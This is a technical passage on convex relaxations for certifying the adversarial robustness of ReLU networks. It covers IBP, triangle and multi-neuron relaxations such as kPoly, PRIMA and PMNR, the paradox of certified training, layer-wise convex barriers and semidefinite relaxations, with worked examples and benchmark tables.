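*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question for tighter relaxations, with no error allowed. The paper defines a relaxation as precise for a network if, on every box of inputs, its bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum. The table shows which functions can be computed by a finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. All the functions are continuous and piecewise linear, as is every function that a ReLU network computes.

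| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Two or more inputs, monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | not all | not all | not all |
| Two lines, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open in 2023 | not all |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | not all |

IBP succeeds on monotone functions of one input because we can build them from steps like the nested form above. All the steps reach their largest values at the same end of the input interval, so adding the separate maxima gives a value the function attains.

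IBP fails on the convex function |x|. If we write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1], IBP adds the first term's maximum, at x = 1, to the second's, at x = -1, and gets an upper bound of 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues credit Mirman's group with proving that no other ReLU network for |x| fixes this. The triangle relaxation gives the exact upper bound for this network, because its two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2, add up to 1.

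The same argument works for every convex function of one input. The function itself bounds the convex hull of its graph from below, and the straight line between the graph's two ends bounds it from above. If we add several convex functions, their upper lines add up to the upper line of the sum, so relaxing each ReLU separately does not loosen the bound.

The triangle is also precise for more networks that compute the same function. A convex function with k changes of slope is a linear term plus k ReLUs with positive weights, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. This gives 2^k networks, and the triangle is precise for all of them. With the lower slope fixed at 0, only one network made of a constant and such ReLUs is precise. For |x|, that network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). For the equivalent network -x + 2 ReLU(x) on [-1, 1], slope 0 gives a lower bound of -1, while the triangle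 gives 0.

### The two-input maximum

The argument fails for functions of two inputs, even when there is only one unstable neuron, as in max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x - y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input lies in [-1, 1] and its upper line is (x - y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true value there is 1. The triangle allows the ReLU to output 1/2 at this corner, where x - y is 0, because it contains the midpoint of (-1, 0) and (1, 1), the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph.

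Baader and colleagues prove by contradiction that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum avoids the looseness of the best single-neuron bound.

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. We can therefore find a small square around a point on the line x = y in which each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly where x = y. If the square is small enough, the proven intervals show this too.
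2. All the unstable ReLUs in this square depend only on x - y. Working through the layers, we can merge them into a single ReLU(x - y) plus a linear term without loosening the triangle bound.
3. To compute the maximum, the merged network must be y + ReLU(x - y). After rescaling the small square to the unit square, the calculation above shows that the triangle bound is loose.
4. The original network's bound is no tighter than the merged network's, so it is loose as well.

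Since max(x, y) never decreases when x or y increases, its largest value on a box is at the upper corner. The exact answer is trivial to compute this way, so the failure comes from relaxing neurons one at a time.

The theorem rules out a network with zero error on every box, but not one with small error. On a square of side s centered on the line x = y, the upper bound for y + ReLU(x - y) is too high by s/2. The approximation theorem for IBP also holds for the triangle relaxation, which is tighter, so for any chosen tolerance there is a network whose error is below it. The large gaps that Salman and colleagues measured in trained networks therefore don't follow from the impossibility theorem.

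### Weights, width and depth

Tang tried to relate the size of the error to a network's weights and dimensions. The results are weak evidence about real networks because the paper is marked as preliminary, analyses only the parallelogram relaxation, and makes strong assumptions about the weights.

The most general result is an upper limit on the error. For each unstable neuron, Tang multiplies the height of its parallelogram by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound, then adds the products. The formula shows how large weights after an unstable neuron magnify its error. In the example network, the parallelograms of r1 and r2 have height e and coefficients of size 1, and that of r3 has height e/2 and a coefficient of size 1/2. The limit is therefore 2.25e, which even on this small network is 80% more than the parallelogram bound's actual error of 1.25e.

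For one hidden layer and random inputs, Tang derives a minimum for the average error in a neuron's lower bound. This minimum grows with the radius, the size of the neuron's weights and how evenly those weights are spread over the inputs. The error comes from the negative outputs that the parallelogram allows, so a lower slope of 0 or plain IBP removes it. It is unrelated to the limits of the triangle relaxation.

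Tang also describes a "phase transition" with depth in networks where every layer has d neurons, no biases and weights all equal to 1/d^p. As layers are added, the error shrinks towards zero if p is above 1, and its average grows without limit if p is below 1. With 100 neurons per layer, weights of 0.001 divide the error by ten at each layer and weights of 0.1 multiply it by ten. But all these weights are positive, so every ReLU after the first layer is always on. The network's scores therefore grow or shrink by the same factor as the error, and depth does not make the bound any looser relative to them.

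### How training changes the gap

How loose a bound is depends on the network's weights, so training can tighten it. Certified training applies an ordinary classification loss to worst-case scores, using a proven lower bound for the correct class and proven upper bounds for the other classes. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by making the network more robust or by making it easier to bound. In principle, a network can become easier to bound without changing the function it computes, as the nested form of the falling step shows. But Baader and colleagues note that, in practice, training with IBP restricts the network so strongly that its accuracy on ordinary inputs suffers severely.

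Salman and colleagues found that LP-ALL came much closer to the true robust error after certified training than after adversarial training. They concluded that their barrier need not be a problem for training networks with low certified error. They also wrote that tighter estimates should "without a doubt" lead to better results, but for training, experiments have mostly shown the opposite.

### The paradox of certified training

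*On the Paradox of Certified Training* compared five relaxations on the same tasks. One of them, hBox, keeps stable neurons as exact linear expressions and uses IBP's box for unstable ones. The researchers usually certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, since this tends to give the best result. The perturbation radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing images), and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

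The table gives the percentage of images certified after training. "Dense" networks have five layers, and "conv." networks are convolutional, with three or four layers. To measure tightness, the researchers took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of certified images against the radius and computed the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

| Relaxation in training | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
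|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP is by far the loosest relaxation on an ordinary network, but training with it gave the best result in five of the six columns. CROWN-IBP was slightly better in the sixth, the dense FashionMNIST network. Tighter relaxations sometimes did better than looser ones, since CROWN-IBP beat the looser hBox in four columns and DeepZ beat hBox in three, so some property other than tightness must matter.

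A short theorem in the paper suggests that the optimizer is the reason a tighter relaxation can give worse results in training. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies with the same weights, so its best weights certify at least as many images. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, yet on the dense MNIST network hBox certified 57.0% of images and IBP 74.0%. Gradient descent must have missed weights with which hBox would certify at least 74.0%. The argument doesn't cover CROWN, which can be looser than IBP on some neurons.

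### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

The researchers proposed that two properties make a loss hard to optimize. One is discontinuity. As we saw, CROWN's bound jumps when the rule for the lower slope switches from 0 to 1, and CROWN-IBP has the same problem. The hBox bound jumps when a neuron changes between stable and unstable.

The jump in hBox appears with two identical neurons that both output ReLU(x + w), where the input x is between -1 and 1 and w is a trainable bias. Their difference is always 0. For w between -1 and 1, hBox lets each neuron vary separately between 0 and 1 + w, so its lower bound on the difference is -1 - w, which approaches -2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable and the bound jumps to 0. Just below 1, gradient ascent on the bound lowers w, away from the jump. The bound can still reach 0 this way, but only at w = -1, where both neurons turn off.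 DeepZ has no such jumps, because its parallelogram shrinks continuously to the exact line as a neuron becomes stable. IBP has none either, because it never switches to an exact line. It computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's using only weighted sums and ReLUs, which are continuous.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds become as functions of δ when the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u - l, which also depends on δ, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. Adding ratios with different denominators raises the degree. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formulas allow degrees up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN and up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, while IBP and hBox stay at 1. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets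 stuck. In one test, DeepZ's bound was tighter than IBP's at every point along the gradient direction, but the optimizer stopped at a worse value with DeepZ than with IBP.

Every relaxation in the table except IBP has at least one of these defects. That fits the explanation, but five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of tightness, continuity and sensitivity. In a more controlled experiment, researchers widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU. When they widened each end by a constant amount, certified robustness on the convolutional MNIST network fell steadily, from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 73.4% with 2 and 13.4% with 5. Tightness therefore does help when the loss remains continuous and insensitive.

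They then added jumps by making the widening repeatedly rise from 0 to 2 and drop back to 0 as an interval's end moved. The researchers considered all these versions about equally tight, and each is tighter than a constant widening of 2. Training certified 78.3% of images with one jump per unit of movement, compared with 73.4% for the constant widening. It certified 68.0% with 100 jumps per unit, 24.9% with 300, and 11.3% with 1,000, which is about what a network achieves by assigning every image to the same digit. This is good evidence that discontinuity alone can ruin training. The paper has no comparable experiment for sensitivity.

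Repairing the tighter relaxations was difficult. Always using slope 1 for CROWN's lower line removes the jumps from switching slopes, but creates new ones when a neuron turns off, because the lower bound then changes from z to the exact value 0. Keeping the line z for neurons that are always off removes these jumps too, but makes the bound much looser. Networks trained with either version were worse than those trained with CROWN. The researchers tried all suitable combinations of linear bounds and found none that outperformed IBP.

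### Ways around the paradox

One solution is to start training with a tight relaxation and gradually shift to IBP. The full CROWN-IBP training method does this by mixing the two losses, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports that it often does better than IBP alone.

Another approach is to tighten IBP's bounds by giving up soundness during training. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, the state-of-the-art methods in 2024 did this to restrict the network less. An unsound bound in the training loss is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

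Gaussian loss smoothing changes the loss itself by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump into a steep but continuous slope. In the earlier example of CROWN's discontinuity, the bound drops from 1 to w as soon as the weight w becomes positive. At w = 0.05 the ordinary slope is +1, so gradient ascent moves away from weights at or below zero, where the bound is much better. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope there to about -2.8, so gradient ascent moves towards those weights instead. However, the average has to be estimated from many noisy copies of the network, and each copy needs its own bound.

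Baader and colleagues' theorems suggest that solving the optimization problem would be worthwhile. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations are precise for more functions and for more networks per function. The researchers hypothesize that real training would therefore have more good networks available to it. Their theorem on the two-input maximum also implies that even a perfect optimizer would still be limited by single-neuron relaxations, and they suggest training with more precise methods.

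A table like the one above may also give an incomplete comparison of training methods, because each method has settings that trade accuracy on ordinary inputs for certified robustness, and the table shows only one setting per method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) argues that tuning for a single objective can obscure a method's true performance, and proposes comparing Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front consists of the results that none of its other settings beats on both measures. The paper gives every method the same tuning budget, but it compares only methods based on IBP, so it doesn't settle whether a tighter relaxation would win with a better optimizer.

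## Linear constraints over several inputs or several neurons

The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to the number z that enters it, not to the inputs that produced z or to what other neurons receive from the same inputs. Adding linear constraints that capture either kind of information takes the bound past the single-neuron barrier.

### One ReLU as a function of all its inputs

In the example network, the triangle allows r1 to be 1.5e at the input (e, 0), where its true value is e. Two simple bounds exclude this point:

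- r1 ≤ x1 + e
- r1 ≤ x2 + e

The neurons r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and r2 = ReLU(x1 - x2) have inputs x1 and x2 between -e and e. The output r1 is at most x1 + e and at most x2 + e. When r1 is off, it equals 0, and both bounds hold because no input is below -e. When it is on, it equals x1 + x2, and both bounds hold because neither input exceeds e. By the same argument, r2 is at most min(x1, -x2) + e. The triangle's upper line for r1, (x1 + x2)/2 + e, is the average of the two new bounds on r1, so it is never tighter than the smaller one.

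Adding r1 ≤ x2 + e and r2 ≤ e - x2 gives r1 + r2 ≤ 2e. Since r3 is at least 0, the margin is at least 1 - 2e, which raises the certified radius from 0.4 to 0.5.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives all the bounds of this kind for a ReLU with any number of inputs. Let y = ReLU(w·x + b), and let each input x_i range over a known interval. Write p_i for the end of that interval where w_i x_i is smallest, and q_i for the other end. For a set I of inputs, let v(I) be the pre-activation value when the inputs in I sit at p_i and all others at q_i. Then for every set I and further input h such that v(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes v negative,

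y ≤ Σ w_i(x_i - p_i) + v(I) × (x_h - p_h)/(q_h - p_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

We only need to check this at the corners of the input box, because the right side is linear and the ReLU is convex, so the ReLU's excess over the right side is largest at a corner. If x_h = q_h at that corner, the last term is v(I). The sum adds the increase in pre-activation from each input in I that is at q_i instead of p_i. Moving inputs outside I away from q_i can only lower the pre-activation, so the right side is at least the pre-activation. If x_h = p_h, the last term is zero, but the pre-activation is at most the same sum plus a negative number. The right side is never negative, so the inequality also holds where the ReLU outputs zero.

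These inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the input bounds, exactly describe the convex hull of the ReLU over the box, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter if only the box is known. Ross Anderson and colleagues had earlier reached the same hull through a mixed-integer formulation, which needs an extra variable for every neuron.

The gain over the triangle can be large, because for some neurons with n inputs the triangle allows an output that is too high by an amount proportional to n. For the two-input maximum from the previous section, y + ReLU(x - y) on the unit square, the new inequalities give ReLU(x - y) ≤ 1 - y, which lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value of 1. The impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues still holds, since it concerns relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation value alone.

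### Finding the inequality that matters

An unstable neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d of these upper bounds, and it can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. For two inputs, the minimum and maximum are both 2, as in the example. For 100 inputs, the maximum is about 5 × 10^30, which is too many to list.

A verifier needs only the inequalities that the current solution violates. Given a point (x, y), it can find the most violated one as follows.

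1. For each input, compute how far x_i has moved from p_i towards q_i, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
3. Add them to I in that order for as long as v(I) stays at or above zero. The input that would make it negative is h.
4. Compare y with the right side of the inequality for this I and h. If y is no larger, the point satisfies all the upper bounds.

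Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and the paper also gives a version that takes linear time.

At the false point with x = (e, 0) and r1 = 1.5e, the fractions are 1 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, so x2 comes first. Starting from v = 2e, adding x2 lowers v to 0, and adding x1 would lower it to -2e. So I contains x2, h is x1, and the inequality is r1 ≤ x2 + e. Here it limits r1 to e, so the value 1.5e violates it.

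### Two algorithms, and what they certified

OptC2V uses these inequalities as cutting planes, constraints that a solver adds only when its current solution violates them. To bound a neuron, it solves the linear program with triangle relaxations, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves the program again. The experiments used three rounds of this and started over for each neuron.

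FastC2V needs no linear-programming solver. It first runs the backward pass with DeepPoly's lines to find the worst input. A forward pass with the same lines then assigns a value to every neuron. Wherever these values violate an inequality, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality, and then it runs the backward pass again.

On the example network, DeepPoly's bound is 1 - 3e, attained at x1 = e for any x2. If FastC2V takes x2 = 0, the forward pass sets r1 and r2 to 1.5e, the new upper lines are x2 + e and e - x2, and the second backward pass gives 1 - 2e. This is tighter than the triangle program's 1 - 2.5e, even though FastC2V uses only two lines per ReLU. If FastC2V takes x2 = e instead, it replaces only r2's line and the bound stays at 1 - 3e. A new line can also be looser than the old one at other inputs, so FastC2V keeps the best bound from all its passes.

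The paper tested both algorithms on networks from ERAN, a public verification collection. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. The triangle program computes every neuron's interval by linear programming, as LP-ALL does. The last column counts correctly classified images on which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could certify more. The names of the first four networks give the number of hidden layers and their width. (The paper calls them 6x100, 9x100 and so on, which overstates the number of hidden layers by one.)

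| Network | Epsilon | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (136.7) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (385.6) | 384 (759.4) | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218.2) | 601 (402.8) | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,824.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 911 |
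| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 746 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102.0) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (104.8) | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and was 2.5 to 49 times faster on those six, so one well-chosen upper line per neuron usually helped certification more than the triangle's second lower line. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program and certified more images on every network. It closed 23% to 46% of the gap between the triangle program and the attack's limit. The gains were smallest on the last two networks in the table, the only two with certified or adversarial training.

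### Joint constraints on two neurons

With the new inequalities, the linear program for the example network has its minimum at the centre of the square, where it sets r1 = r2 = e although the true values are both 0. The hull allows r1 = e because the average of r1 over the corners (e, e) and (-e, -e) is e, and it allows r2 = e because the same is true of r2 over (e, -e) and (-e, e). No single weighted average of points gives both values, but only a constraint that contains both r1 and r2 can exclude the combination.

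In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues derived linear constraints over several neurons by taking the convex hull of their ReLUs jointly. Their verifier is called kPoly, where k is the number of neurons in a group.

For r1 and r2, the pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2 fill the diamond from the previous section. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 cut it into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each. The hull therefore needs only the triangles' corners, which give five points (z1, z2, r1, r2):

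- (0, 0, 0, 0)
- (2e, 0, 2e, 0)
- (0, 2e, 0, 2e)
- (-2e, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, -2e, 0, 0)

The hull of these five points in four dimensions has five faces. Four of them are the lower sides of the two triangle relaxations, r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ z1, r2 ≥ 0 and r2 ≥ z2. The fifth passes through every point except the origin and gives the constraint 2r1 + 2r2 ≤ z1 + z2 + 2e, which is the same as

r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + e.

This limit makes the bound on the margin exact, at 1 - 1.5e, so the certified radius rises to the robust radius of 2/3.

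Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with the same two neurons at e = 1, which feed a neuron that receives r1 + 2r2. The triangle program gives an upper bound of 5 on this sum, and the joint constraint lowers the bound to 4, the true maximum.

### How kPoly treats a whole layer

In a deeper layer, the exact set of pre-activations is not available, and hundreds of neurons may be unstable. kPoly takes four steps.

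1. It divides the unstable neurons into separate groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the pre-activations with coefficients -1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k - 1 constraints, which is 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three. In the example, the 8 constraints describe the diamond exactly.
3. It cuts the resulting shape into 2^k pieces, one for each on/off combination, and computes the convex hull of the pieces in the 2k-dimensional space of inputs and outputs.
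4. It adds the faces of all the hulls to the linear program.

The computation needed for an exact hull can grow exponentially with k, the number of neurons in the group. kPoly computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three neurons. For groups of five, it combines the constraints from all ten subsets of three, which is looser than the exact five-neuron hull.

On an MNIST network with hidden layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box of possible outputs. It fell from about 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. Because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, its volume shrinks far more than its sides, which shorten on average by a factor of about 5 with pairs and about 8 with groups of three.

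The clearest test of the joint constraints used the first 100 perturbation balls for the MNIST ConvSmall network. kPoly certified 35 of them, but only 20 when it used the triangle relaxation alone. With randomly chosen groups of neurons it certified 34, so the rule for choosing groups mattered little on this network. The results for the fully connected networks are harder to interpret because kPoly also used an exact mixed-integer encoding for one layer.

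### PRIMA

Constraints on non-overlapping groups don't capture dependencies between neurons in different groups, so using more groups and letting them overlap gives tighter bounds. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made this practical by replacing the exact convex hull with an approximation that is fast to compute. It divides each layer into sets of 50 or 100 neurons and chooses many groups of three within each set, limiting how many neurons any two groups may share. It can handle up to a hundred times as many groups as kPoly.

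The approximation saves time by adding one output variable at a time, so that most of the work happens in fewer dimensions. We can follow it on r1 and r2. PRIMA first cuts the diamond at z1 = 0 and z2 = 0. In the left half, where z1 ≤ 0, it adds r2 and takes the hull of the upper and lower pieces, which gives

2r2 ≤ z1 + z2 + 2e.

The right half gives 2r2 ≤ -z1 + z2 + 2e. PRIMA then adds r1, which is 0 in the left half and z1 in the right half. Both inequalities follow from 2r1 + 2r2 ≤ z1 + z2 + 2e, which is the same constraint as kPoly's. The hull of the two halves contains this constraint.

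Each of these hulls combines only two shapes. PRIMA computes it in a dual space, where each face of a shape becomes a corner and the hull of two shapes becomes the intersection of their duals. To find the corners of this intersection, it draws lines from the corners of one dual shape that lie inside the other to those that lie outside, and records where each line first crosses a boundary. It then swaps the two shapes and repeats the process. This procedure can miss corners, but each missing corner only removes a constraint in the original space, so the relaxation becomes looser but remains sound.

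This approximation takes polynomial time and is exact in up to three dimensions. For one group of four ReLUs, it took less than 50 milliseconds, while computing the exact hull took several minutes. Still, Müller and colleagues found that many groups of three worked better than a smaller number of large groups.

The next table compares how many of the first 1,000 images each method certified, again with average seconds in brackets. The times come from different machines, so only large differences mean much.

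| Network | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 441 (307) | 429 (137) | 510 (159) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 369 (171) | 384 (759) | 428 (301) | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 574 (187) | 601 (403) | 690 (224) | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 506 (464) | 528 (3,451) | 624 (395) | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 736 (40) | 771 (102) | 775 (11) | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 399 (86) | 398 (105) | 446 (13) | 482 |
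| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 459 (346) | not tested | 483 (176) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 245 (91) | not tested | 249 (64) | 290 |

OptC2V treats each ReLU separately, yet it was about as precise as kPoly. The convex hull over a neuron's inputs and the convex hull over a group of neurons exclude different points that the network cannot produce, so neither method is tighter in general. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* suggests combining the two methods.

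On the four fully connected networks, PRIMA certified 44 to 96 more images than the better of the other two methods. Joint constraints account for only part of this gain, because PRIMA also tightened the intervals with linear programs and used an exact mixed-integer encoding in one layer. On convolutional networks, it encoded some of the last neurons exactly. On the 8 × 200 network, PRIMA still could not certify about a third of the images on which the attack had failed.

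Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with beta-CROWN, which uses branch and bound on a GPU. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images. For one network, PRIMA certified 57 images and beta-CROWN certified 43, with PRIMA taking less than half the time. For another, PRIMA certified 43 and beta-CROWN 46, with PRIMA taking slightly longer.

### Constraints for a few selected neurons

kPoly and PRIMA generate constraints for all the unstable neurons of the layers they treat jointly, although many of these constraints may have no effect on the final bound. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time. They adapt a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. The rule bounds the network's output with the neuron on and with it off, and scores the neuron by how wide the resulting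 range is. Their method, PMNR, picks the layer with the highest total score and the highest-scoring neurons in it. It repeats the whole procedure up to ten times.

PMNR doesn't compute a hull. It fixes the left side of each constraint in advance and looks for the smallest valid number on the right. For two neurons with upper slopes λ1 and λ2, one family of constraints is

±(r1 - λ1 z1) ± (r2 - λ2 z2) ≤ t.

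Two neurons give four sign choices. Three neurons give 20 constraints, including those that use only two of the three. To find t, PMNR maximizes a relaxed version of the left side for each on/off combination and keeps the largest result, since the constraint must hold for every combination.

In the example network, both slopes are 1/2. With two plus signs, the left side equals x1 when both neurons are on, x2 when only r1 is on, -x2 when only r2 is on, and -x1 when both are off. Its maximum is e in every case, so t = e and the constraint is again r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + e.

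Shmuel and Katz added PMNR to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that normally uses DeepPoly for its bounds. They used PMNR for the first round of bounding and kept DeepPoly for the later ones. The table shows how many queries Marabou decided within 235 minutes each, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, so these are not counts of certified images. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. "PMNR-ALL" applies the same constraints to nearly all the unstable neurons.

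| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two networks with curved activations | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

On piecewise-linear networks, 65 of the 71 additional queries come from a single network, so how much PMNR helps depends on the network. The poor result of PMNR-ALL supports selecting neurons, at least when each constraint takes this long to compute. But PMNR-ALL is Shmuel and Katz's own stand-in for methods that treat all neurons. They leave a comparison with kPoly and PRIMA, whose constraints take much less time to compute, to future work.

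### Why joint constraints remain incomplete

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but even grouping all the neurons in a layer does not guarantee exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove this for the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of a whole layer at once. For any input polytope and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum that exceeds this relaxation's bound by at least T.

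The proof uses a network whose first layers have a non-convex reachable set and whose later layers take their smallest value at a false point in the hull. We can extend the example network in this way. Recall that at e = 0.4 no input produces (r1, r2, r3) = (0.2, 0.2, 0), although this point lies midway between two reachable ones. Now let the margin be

r3 + |r1 - 0.2| + |r2 - 0.2| - 0.1,

where a second hidden layer computes each absolute value with two ReLUs. If r1 and r2 are both positive, r3 is half their sum, and the margin is smallest at r1 = r2 = 0.2, where it is 0.1. If either is zero, its absolute value alone contributes 0.2, so the margin is again at least 0.1. The network is therefore robust on this ball. The hull of the first layer contains (0.2, 0.2, 0), where the margin would be -0.1, and constraints on the second layer cannot remove it. Even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation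 fails to certify the network. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

The original example network has no second hidden layer, so its margin is linear in r1, r2 and r3, and the false points in the hull cannot lower the minimum. The joint constraint can therefore be exact for this network. This does not contradict the theorem, under which every such relaxation fails on some network, but not necessarily on this one.

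Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a relaxation takes the exact hull of any r consecutive layers. If we separate the two parts of the extended network with r or more layers that only copy their inputs, no constraint spans both parts, and the relaxation still includes the false point. Mao and colleagues show that this works even if r grows with the network, as long as it stays below a fixed fraction of the depth. Only a relaxation that takes the hull of the entire network at once is exact for all networks, and computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues propose calling this limit a "universal convex barrier" because it is not specific to single neurons.

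### Adding neurons or dividing the input

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the layer-by-layer hull exact. One is to change the network, without changing the function it computes on the given inputs, by adding ReLUs that carry copies of the input through the hidden layers so that later constraints can include it. Every continuous piecewise linear function therefore has some ReLU network that this relaxation bounds exactly. They do not offer the construction as a practical algorithm, because computing the hull for the enlarged network may be intractable.

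Much less is enough for simple functions. The network y + ReLU(x - y) computes the maximum of two inputs, and its second neuron passes y along unchanged. A constraint that includes this neuron, ReLU(x - y) ≤ 1 - y, makes the upper bound exact, as we saw above. kPoly would not produce this constraint, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one. Nesting two-input maxima gives an exact bound for the maximum of any number of inputs.

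The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces that stay convex as they pass through the network's layers. The hull then adds no false points, so bounding each piece separately and taking the smallest result gives the exact minimum. In the extended example, cutting the square along its diagonals gives four triangles. The reachable set of (r1, r2, r3) is convex for each triangle, and the smallest of the four bounds is the true minimum of 0.1.

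A verifier that splits on the state of every ReLU would have to consider 13 on/off patterns for the same network. More generally, Mao and colleagues show that the layer-by-layer hull never needs a division into more pieces than there are patterns. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and each piece requires a hull that takes a lot of computation. They therefore recommend using joint constraints to bound the cases inside a complete method such as branch and bound.

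## Semidefinite relaxations and Euclidean perturbations

A verifier has to build joint linear constraints group by group, and their number grows quickly. A semidefinite relaxation couples all the neurons of a layer at once through products of their values. It takes much longer to solve than a linear program, but it suits Euclidean perturbations, which interval-based verifiers handle poorly.

### Writing ReLU with products

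Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of y = ReLU(z):

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y - z) = 0

The last line forces y to be either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of these. An input range can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since x lies in [l, u] exactly when (x - l)(x - u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x - lu. The relaxation then takes three steps.

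1. Put the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs into a vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ. It contains every value and every product of two values.
2. Rewrite the constraints in terms of the entries of P. They are now linear, because y² and yz are entries or sums of entries.
3. A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one, and this is the only non-convex condition left. Drop it and require only that P is positive semidefinite, which means that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. The matrix vvᵀ always passes this test, because aᵀvvᵀa = (a·v)².

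The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. In deeper networks, the same constraints apply to each layer, including a range constraint on every hidden activation. Without those range constraints, Raghunathan and colleagues certified fewer than 10% of their test images.

### How the matrix couples neurons

Without the rank condition, the entry for z² can be larger than the square of the entry for z. For example, averaging the matrices for the inputs x1 = e and x1 = -e gives an allowed matrix whose entry for x1 is 0 and whose entry for x1² is e².

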